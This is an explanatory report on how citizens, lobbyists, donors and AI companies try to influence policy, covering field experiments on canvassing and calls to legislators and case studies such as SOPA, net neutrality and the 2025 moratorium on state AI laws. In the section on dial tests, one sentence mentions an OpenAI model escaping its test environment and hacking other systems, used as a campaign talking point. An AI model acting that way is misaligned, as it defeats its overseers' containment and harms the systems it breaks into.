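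### Why election campaigns change so few votes

The results for ordinary election campaigns are much worse. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, testing visits, phone calls, mail and advertisements. The table gives the average effect on the vote, in percentage points, from the paper's analysis of the earlier research.

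| Type of vote and contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

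The best estimate is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 of the people they contact close to a general election. Earlier contact seems to work at first, but the effect fades before election day. The estimates for primaries and for early contact are uncertain, since both intervals include zero, but the estimate for ballot measures is much more certain.

Kalla and Broockman's main explanation is that voters in a general election already know which party each candidate belongs to. Most people agree with their own party on the issues, so another leaflet gives them little reason to switch. By election day they have also heard most of what they care to know from the news. Ballot measures have no party labels, and many voters have thought about them much less.

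This also helps explain why arguments without stories failed on immigration but worked in ballot campaigns. In ten of twelve tests, mail alone moved votes on a ballot measure by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Information may be enough to persuade people who have no firm opinion, but even a good conversation has a small effect on people who do, and sometimes none, as on abortion.

There are exceptions even in general elections. The nine new experiments were with Working America, a national canvassing organisation that ran trials early in the campaign to see which voters would respond. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). INDY Week reports that deep canvassing also increased support for Joe Biden. But few campaigns on AI have the money to run large trials first.

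Opinion on AI is probably closer to opinion on a ballot measure than to party loyalty, because the parties' positions are less fixed on AI than on older issues. Persuasion may therefore be easier now than it will be if Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides. But changing the result of an election over AI is harder than winning a local vote on a data centre.

### Talk among friends and family

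People may listen more to a friend than to a canvasser. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites research from the 1940s and 1950s which found that conversations with respected people in a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. That research was not experimental, and people tend to choose friends who already agree with them, so two friends may vote the same way without either having persuaded the other.

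Kalla and Broockman's experiments can't show whether people who had these conversations changed the minds of others in their household, because the researchers assigned everyone in a household to the same kind of conversation. They did this so that a wife in the comparison group, for example, wouldn't hear about the visit from her husband.

Suppose canvassers persuade 100 people, and every ten people persuaded, whether by a canvasser or by someone else, go on to persuade two more. The 100 would persuade 20, who would persuade 4, and so on, for a total of about 125. If every ten persuaded five more, the total would be 200. The total would grow without limit only if each person persuaded at least one other, which is unlikely when ten minutes with a trained canvasser changes so few minds.

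### Which messages about AI people like

Campaigners have tested many messages about AI, but most of the tests measure which messages people like. In the survey for the UK AI Compass, Stone played people five recorded messages while they moved a slider to show how persuasive they found each one. Afterwards, they scored each message out of 100.

| Message | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI companies should get consent and pay before using creative work | 75.4 |
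| An independent regulator should be able to switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers and unions should have a say in how companies use AI | 72.2 |
| Safeguards should keep AI under human control in the long term | 70.4 |
| Flexible rules should make the UK a leader in trusted AI | 67.1 |

Stone concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. This is plausible, but the messages differed in subject as well as structure, and only about eight points separated the best from the worst. Everyone heard all five messages, so there was no comparison group to show whether any of them changed support for a policy.

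Stone also asked people some policy questions before and after showing them information about how favourably the public viewed AI companies. The lead for protecting copyright over giving AI companies access rose from 42 points to 52. There was no comparison group that didn't see the information, so the rise could have come from answering a long survey about AI. Stone randomised the wording of a question on how important it was for the UK to create strong AI laws. Adding "rather than relying on technology from the United States" raised the result by 10 points, while adding "before China does" raised it by 2. But people who saw different endings were answering slightly different questions, so their views on regulation may not have changed.

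Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while the risk of human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Yet they say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilising the public. They explain that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, accidents involving AI could make warnings about catastrophe more persuasive.

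Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a way to combine the two kinds of message. In focus groups that July and August, a story worked with both conservatives and liberals if it began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. The groups were small and had no random assignment, so they can help identify a message without measuring its effect.

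### Randomised tests of arguments about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger test, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined both.

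When given no statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each statement changed that share and the share who gave job losses as a reason.

| Statement | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

These effects are larger than those of deep canvassing on support for immigration policies, but Battiston and colleagues measured them in the same survey, so they may have faded soon afterwards. The statements affected people's policy choices less obviously. All three slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, such as stricter regulation or breaking them up. Even the optimistic statement increased support, perhaps because it made people think about the subject.

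Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of real petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign one, even though the balanced statement increased demand for political action. About 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% did.

The statements also brought people's views closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on optimists and the optimistic one had more effect on pessimists. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why political parties, which look for issues that divide voters, had not emphasized AI much. That may be changing, since data centres became a major issue in the 2026 midterms.

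Arguments about a person's own job may change their support for some policies but not others. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task in their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite a study that found that job losses from offshoring increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers, but losses from technology don't have the same effect.

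### Organised discussions and who has to act on them

People can also discuss policy in an organised setting, where they hear from both sides before deciding. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs a version of this as an online questionnaire. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 US adults considered a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before companies or agencies could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job.

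People read five arguments for the proposal and five against it. Many found both sides convincing. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first one against convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. This is better evidence that support for testing can survive opposing arguments than a one-line poll question would provide. But people were not asked for their verdict on the proposal before they read the arguments, so the results can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. People also read alone, without talking to each other.

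Congress had no duty to respond. The Program for Public Consultation points to a similar bill, Senator Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, which would require companies to assess the effects of AI used in high-risk areas. As with other AI bills, wide public support did not guarantee it a vote.

A citizens' assembly involves much more discussion. The organisers, usually a government or parliament, choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations, which are normally only advisory.

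Ireland's is the best-known example of a successful citizens' assembly. In 2017 the assembly, which had 99 citizen members, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament did not have to agree, but the government called a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. But campaigners had worked on the issue for decades and opinion was already changing, so the assembly may have affected the timing more than the result.

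President Macron made a stronger promise to the 150 members of France's climate assembly, telling them that their proposals would go to parliament, a referendum or regulators "without filter". The promise was not legally binding. Macron rejected three of the 149 proposals straight away, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. An assembly on AI could face the same problem if its members recommended something that ministers or companies strongly opposed.

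Online collective dialogues let many more people take part. Participants write short proposals and vote on each other's, and software finds the ones that different groups support. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used this method to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The company was not obliged to use them in its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. The public had some influence, but Anthropic chose the question, selected the participants and decided which answer to adopt.

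### From changed opinions to changed policy

Persuading enough people to change a national policy would take a very large number of conversations. Raising support among US adults by one percentage point means persuading about 2.7 million people. If canvassers gain one supporter for every 45 people they reach, as they may have done on immigration, this would take about 120 million conversations.

Persuasion probably has a small effect on policy. In Gilens and Page's data, one extra percentage point of public support is associated with an increase of less than half a percentage point in a proposal's chance of adoption, and some of that link may have other causes. Persuasion could matter more in a single town or an undecided legislator's district, where far fewer people need to change their minds.

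Most Americans already say they want more regulation of AI, so canvassers might achieve more by asking supporters to act than by trying to persuade opponents. The deep canvassing surveys measured prejudice and support for policies. To learn whether conversation affects policy, researchers would also have to find out whether people then contacted a legislator and whether that changed the legislator's vote.

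## Experiments and records on contacting lawmakers, lobbying and campaign money

In 2018, 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the previous year, and 40% in the previous five years, according to the economist Lucy Page. A few field experiments have measured how messages from the public affect legislators' votes.

### Emails and phone calls before a vote

In an experiment that Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published in 2009, supporters of a bill on smoke-free workplaces emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators. The emails, about three per recipient, raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends sending such messages. Three emails are more noticeable in New Hampshire than in most places, because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.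 Bergan called the effect substantial and suggested that phone calls might work even better, in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work* (2009).

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested constituents' phone calls to Michigan legislators. In 2011, a coalition in the state was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to vote for it. It immediately connected those who agreed. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or to none.

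Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 points more likely to vote for the bill. Receiving more calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough. The effect did not clearly differ between parties, or between safe and competitive districts.

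The estimate is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* describes the results from both states as statistically significant, which usually means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. But an interval centered on 12 points that barely excludes zero would extend to almost 24, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

Bergan also expects calls to have less effect on issues that are better known and more partisan. The bullying bill received little news coverage, and few other campaigners were working on it. A technical bill on testing AI models might get as little coverage, but legislators would probably hear from AI companies as well as constituents.

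### How many votes a campaign could move

The Michigan House of Representatives has 110 members, and a bill needs 56 votes to pass. Suppose a bill has 50 supporters, so it needs six more. If calls make each legislator 12 points more likely to vote for it, the number of legislators a campaign would have to target is:

6 ÷ 0.12 = 50

Targeting 50 legislators with 22 calls each would take 1,100 calls and gain six votes on average. If each legislator had an independent 12% chance of switching, the campaign would have about a 56% chance of gaining at least six votes. Targeting 75 legislators, with 1,650 calls, would raise that chance to about 90%.

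The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Effect on each legislator | Average votes gained by targeting all 110 | Legislators to target for an average gain of six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points (the New Hampshire estimate) | 22 | 30 |
| 12 points (the Michigan estimate) | 13 | 50 |
| 6 points | 7 | 100 |
| 3 points | 3 | 200, more than the House has |

The true effect may be smaller than 12 points. The bullying bill passed easily, so most legislators would have voted for it without any calls. If 80% would have done so, a rise to 92% would mean that the calls changed the votes of three in five of the remaining legislators, which is a lot to expect from a few phone calls. The easy victory also means that the calls probably did not decide whether Michigan got the law.

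*Writing Your Representatives* uses a model to extend these results to Congress. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in a state like Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress (plausible range 810,000 to 17 million). A campaign of 19,000 messages would have roughly a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. The model assumes that every message has the same effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Michigan finding that 65 calls worked no better than 22. If the first few calls have most of the effect, campaigners targeting a state legislature would do better to make a few calls to each of many legislators. In Congress a few calls could easily go unnoticed, because members were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

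### Showing legislators what their districts think

Campaigners can also send legislators poll results. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each group had at most 56, and a few votes could change the result considerably.

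Legislators who received a poll might also have told colleagues about it, which would make the two groups' votes more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, at first reported a total effect about twice the original estimate. Other researchers trying to repeat the analysis found a coding error that had made all the legislators look equally close politically. After the correction in 2016, there was too little evidence to say whether the information had spread.

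Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter ran a larger test, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020). They invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, and they judged those opinions no more accurately afterwards. The New Mexico polls may have worked better because they covered proposals that legislators would soon vote on. A campaign group polling a district about AI would probably do best to ask about a specific bill and deliver the results shortly before the vote.

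### How congressional offices count letters and calls

Congressional offices record emails, letters and calls in databases. Staff label each message by subject and by whether the sender supports or opposes a policy, and many offices filter out people who live outside the district. Before a vote, staff can look up the totals. When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one office sorted people into those who wanted to keep the law, those who thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, and those who supported the bill. Judging by its count, most of the constituents who contacted it opposed the bill.

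The totals can badly misrepresent the views of people who don't write. Suppose a district has 600,000 adults, of whom 60% support an AI safety bill and 40% oppose it. If one in 1,000 supporters writes, the office receives 360 letters in favour. If three in 1,000 opponents write, perhaps because their employer has asked them to, it receives 720 against, twice as many, even though most of its constituents want the bill.

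Offices rarely commission polls that would correct the error. Almost nobody writes to them about most bills, so staff often contact those they expect a bill to affect, such as companies, unions, local officials and trade associations. This helps staff learn how a law would work in practice, but it favors groups they already know. On an AI bill, staff can find a company that would have to comply much more easily than someone whom an AI system will wrongly turn down for a job in three years.

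Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed congressional staff in 2016 and found that many badly misjudged public opinion. They also asked staff to imagine that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. Only about four in ten considered the letters even somewhat representative of constituents, but more than half said the letters would be at least somewhat significant in their advice.

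On a four-point scale, staff were 0.92 points more likely to tell their member about 20 letters than about 2. Going from 20 to 200 letters added only 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. If the letters had similar wording, staff were 0.49 points less likely to mention them and gave them less weight. Campaigners may therefore underestimate the effect of twenty people writing in their own words and overestimate that of another hundred copies of a template.

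A 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, produced a similar ranking. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff gave most weight to visits from constituents, then to individual messages, then to lobbyists, and least to form letters, though most said that even form letters had some influence. Staff have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists, so that claim is less believable than their stated preference for individual messages over form letters.

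House offices receive many organised email campaigns through a separate system, which makes them easier to sort and easier to ignore. Companies have adapted by asking employees to write. About a third of the staff in the 2016 survey said letters from a business's employees were very or extremely useful. An AI company with a large office or data centre in a district could use this tactic, and so could a union whose members expect to lose work.

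### Experiments with lobbyists

Professional lobbyists are not always more effective than constituents. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists who already had good relationships in a state legislature. One was a disabled veteran who had worked there as an intern. He met legislators in person and explained four bills, chosen at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. The others were a college's in-house lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges, who sent legislators information about education funding.

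The researchers counted how many legislators publicly supported the proposals by cosponsoring a bill or posting on Twitter.

| Lobbyist and method | Form of support | Without the information | With it | Adjusted difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (±4.1) |
| College lobbyist, by email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (±2.7) |
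| College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (±3.3) |
| Association president, by email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These results make a large effect unlikely in the first three experiments, but they cannot rule out a gain of two or three points in the first. The association president's experiment provides little evidence because none of the 196 legislators tweeted. In both of the college lobbyist's experiments, every legislator received a request to tweet and only some also received a page of research, so the experiments tested the effect of adding the research rather than the effect of asking.

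Camp and colleagues argue that legislators distrust information from lobbyists. Their evidence is that a non-partisan legislative staff member who gave the same briefings as the veteran seemed to have more success. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staff member explained, but two popular bills had come up unusually often in those briefings by chance. After adjustment for this, the staff member's advantage over no briefing was only 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it too could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the same staff member's briefings did have a clear effect, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

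Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and others (2022) found that lobbyists could change a legislator's public position by talking to a staff member over dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol building. The dinners may have allowed a longer conversation, created goodwill or ensured that the staff member paid attention.

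The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments approached legislators once or twice about nearly final proposals. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help write a bill, persuade a committee chair to delay it or get a single clause changed. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that the legislators' staff have no time for. Such help could matter a great deal without changing anybody's mind, and an experiment that counts new supporters would not detect it.

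### Better access for donors

Donating to campaigns may help people get meetings with lawmakers even if it does not change how those lawmakers vote. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet with about a dozen of the group's members from its district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns.

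The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as "active political donors", and those to the other 127 called them "concerned constituents". The emails were otherwise almost identical. All the offices belonged to members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
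| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting, but they were over three times as likely to meet a senior official. The exact ratio is uncertain because such meetings were rare. Only 8 of the 64 offices that heard from donors offered a meeting with the member or a chief of staff, compared with 3 of the 127 that heard from "constituents".

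The email did not mention any donations to that particular legislator or their size. In a summary of the experiment, the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, points out that these were not wealthy donors whom the offices already knew. An executive who has given the maximum donation and met the member several times can probably expect better treatment than the donors in the experiment got. Offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared strongly about the issue. Even if they did, a group whose members can't afford to donate could not send that signal.

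The experiment can't show whether access changed policy, because Congress never voted on the bill and only nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, with no difference between the two groups. But a half-hour meeting with a chief of staff lets people explain a problem to someone who advises the member every day. The public can't see who gets these meetings, though it can look up how a member voted.

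### Why richer lobbies often fail

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors chose 98 issues at random from lobbying records, so that their sample was not limited to famous disputes. They followed the issues through Congress and federal agencies for up to four years. About 60% ended with no change in policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

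One reason is that one side rarely has all the money. A large company may be allied with a small charity on one bill and face another large company on the next. When a rich group threatens an existing policy, those who benefit from it start to spend too. Neither side's spending then seems to have any effect, though a side that stopped spending might lose.

The number of stages a bill must pass also favours the status quo. Suppose a bill has to survive five, such as a committee, each chamber, a final compromise and the president's signature, with a 70% chance at each. Its overall chance is only 17%:

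0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.17

If lobbying raised the chance of passing each stage to 75%, the bill's overall chance would rise to 24%, so it would still probably fail. Legislators also have little time, so many proposals fail without anyone defeating them.

Money can have considerable influence even if it is only weakly linked to success in current disputes. Existing laws partly reflect victories that rich groups won years ago and now only have to defend. Money can also keep a proposal from ever becoming an issue, and such a proposal would not appear among the 98. Gilens and Page found that policy followed interest groups' positions, but they counted the groups on each side, not how much each side spent.

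In AI policy, whether companies benefit from the status quo depends on the dispute. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so companies that oppose one can succeed by delaying it. But a company that wants Congress to override state AI laws has to get a bill through every stage, and a proposed ten-year ban on such laws failed in the Senate despite strong industry support.

### AI companies' lobbying and super PACs

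US law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they took. In 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. In 2024, OpenAI reported about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million.

Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety on social media, so it doesn't measure lobbying on AI alone. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are small compared with all spending on professional lobbying of Congress, which Camp and colleagues put at over $3 billion a year. $6 million is 0.2% of that. But the federal reports leave out lobbying in the states, advertising, and grants to think tanks.

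Much more money has gone into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

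Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded a network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it, a fifth of what the opposing group, Leading the Future, had at its launch. These figures are commitments and donations, not spending. The dispute is therefore partly between AI companies, and ordinary citizens provide little of the money on either side.

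AI companies have a reasonable case for taking part in politics. Their engineers know things about AI systems that few legislators know, and a rule written without that knowledge might require a test that does not work. Companies also have the same right as unions and campaign groups to argue about laws they will have to obey. Leading the Future's supporters argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies down and help China. Anthropic instead argues that companies developing a powerful technology should help bring about sensible rules for it.

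Companies' expertise is a better reason for them to brief legislators than to pay for election advertisements, since a company can explain how a safety test works without spending anything on a campaign. The CREDO experiment also suggests a problem with relying on interested parties for expertise, because donors may reach senior staff more easily than equally knowledgeable independent researchers.

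### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future named him as its first target. Gold reported that Bores lost, but the loss alone does not show that industry money was the cause.

Dahl's definition of influence requires comparing Bores's chance of winning with the chance he would have had without the spending, which nobody knows. The Democratic primary was for an open seat in Manhattan and attracted several strong candidates. In a race between four equally strong candidates, each has a 75% chance of losing. If attacks halve one candidate's chance of winning, the chance of losing rises to 87.5%. Defeat is likely in both cases, so it is only slight evidence that the attacks worked.

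The spending may also have both hurt and helped Bores. Advertising may change more votes in a primary than in a general election, but the attacks brought him publicity and let him present himself to Democrats as the candidate whom technology billionaires feared. His supporters also had money to spend.

The result also does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, because some of the advertisements against Bores were about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than AI. A voter who disliked that job could have voted against him while supporting the RAISE Act.

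Researchers could learn more by comparing many races, including similar ones where the super PACs did not spend. They would have to account for how the groups choose their targets. A super PAC that wants a reputation for winning will support candidates who are already ahead, so its record of victories will overstate its influence.

The defeat could still affect policy by deterring other politicians. A state legislator who sees a one in ten chance that sponsoring an AI bill would attract millions of dollars in attack advertisements may choose another subject, even if the advertisements had no effect on Bores's result. Researchers could test for this by checking whether legislators with ambitions for higher office sponsored fewer AI bills after the primary than colleagues about to retire.

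## Case studies of technology decisions that citizens tried to change

Campaigns over a whole technology combine petitions, lobbying, lawsuits and news coverage, so researchers mostly rely on case studies instead of field experiments. Opponents of a proposal got at least part of what they wanted in four of the five cases below, but they failed to stop the repeal of US net neutrality rules in 2017.

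### SOPA and PIPA, 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) were US bills aimed at foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. They would have let courts order internet providers to block a site, search engines to stop linking to it and payment companies to stop serving it. The film and music industries supported the bills, and PIPA passed its Senate committee unanimously in May 2011.

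Engineers warned that blocking websites would damage the internet's address system, and civil liberties groups warned that a few users' posts could get a whole site shut down. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia replaced its English articles for 24 hours with a page that described the bills and helped readers find their members of Congress. Google covered its logo and collected about 7 million signatures.

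According to a count by the news organisation ProPublica, the number of members of Congress who publicly opposed the bills rose from 31 to 101 in a day, while the number of supporters fell from 80 to 65. Two days after the blackout, congressional leaders postponed both bills, and neither reached a final vote.

A change that large in one day is strong evidence that the blackout affected Congress, but the bills were already in trouble. The White House had published objections four days earlier, the bills' sponsors had begun to retreat on website blocking, and Senator Ron Wyden had promised to obstruct PIPA. Some of the world's most visited websites also opposed the bills, and Google had a commercial interest in defeating them. Millions of people signed petitions or called Congress, but few would have heard of the bills that day without those websites.

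People who want stricter AI rules can't usually count on that kind of help, because the companies with the largest audiences often oppose those rules. An AI company that opposed a bill could copy the tactic by showing a message to everyone who opened its chatbot.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1996, Europe began importing American soya beans that Monsanto had genetically modified (GM) to survive its weedkiller, and companies were applying to grow other GM crops there. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and some farmers' groups campaigned against GM crops with petitions and protests, and a few activists tore up test crops. Shoppers could also refuse to buy GM food. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998.

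In June 1999, five national governments said they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) products until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, by which time it had adopted those rules. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban growing GM crops on their territory, and more than half of them have done so. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

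Europeans largely kept GM crops out of their own fields, but the campaign had much less effect on trade. The EU still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, mainly to feed animals such as cattle and pigs. Most of this soya is GM and comes from North and South America.

Mad cow disease may explain part of the campaign's success. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. GM soya arrived a few months later, when official promises about food were hard to believe. Green parties also joined the governments of France and Germany in the late 1990s, and many European farmers had little to gain from GM crops. Some of the same organisations campaigned in the United States with far less success, so their tactics alone can't explain the result in Europe.

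Citizens' influence doesn't always make policy better. Major scientific reviews have found that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as other foods, so on that question many of the protesters were probably wrong.

### The net neutrality repeal, 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all websites alike and not block them, slow them down or charge them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a US agency led by five commissioners, adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015. Two years later its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal them.

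Large websites joined a day of protest for net neutrality in July 2017, and people called Congress and demonstrated outside Verizon shops. The FCC also received about 22 million public comments, but New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fakes, many using real people's names without their consent. Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality, including 7.7 million from one college student who used software to invent the names.

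The FCC voted 3–2 to repeal the net neutrality rules in December 2017. The fake comments may have made it easier to ignore the real ones, but the evidence of what people wanted was quite clear. A Stanford researcher picked out about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves, and 99.7% of those opposed repeal. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation, 83% of voters opposed it after reading arguments from both sides.

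A better explanation is that the three Republican commissioners had already made up their minds. Pai had voted against the rules in 2015. The law requires an agency to consider the arguments in public comments and give reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to count the comments as votes, even if a million people submit the same argument.

The FCC's earlier decision supports this explanation. About 4 million people commented before the 2015 vote, again mostly in favour of net neutrality, and the FCC adopted the rules 3–2. By then President Obama had publicly asked for them, and Democrats held three of the five seats. The public's position was much the same in both years, but the majority on the commission had changed.

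Opponents of the repeal then tried other institutions. The Senate voted 52–47 in 2018 to restore the rules, but the House never voted. California passed its own net neutrality law, which survived in court. The FCC restored national rules in 2024 under President Biden, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Californians still have protections that opponents of the repeal couldn't save for the whole country, which is one reason AI campaigners care so much about federal preemption of state laws.

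### The moratorium on state AI laws, 2025

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that nearly 100 state laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending. The Senate's version used $500 million of new broadband funding to pressure states. Microsoft and Meta made the ban a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two of the White House's technology advisers supported it.

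*US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) lists consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and religious organisations among the moratorium's opponents. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A handful of Republican senators broke with their party. The Markup (2025) reports that they were worried about deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), jobs and states' rights.

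One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. She then abandoned the deal, saying the new wording could still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

That count greatly overstates how much senators disliked the ban, because Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove it once the deal had collapsed. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted for removal, they needed four Republicans to reach a majority of 51. Two Republicans, Blackburn and Susan Collins, sponsored the amendment, so a campaign that persuaded two more could have decided the outcome.

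It is unclear how much ordinary citizens contributed. Governors and attorneys general had their own reason to object, because the ban would have taken power from them. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, so she might have opposed the ban even if no constituent had called her. But such state laws existed partly because musicians, parents and other groups had asked for them, so citizens may have influenced the Senate through earlier campaigns in the states.

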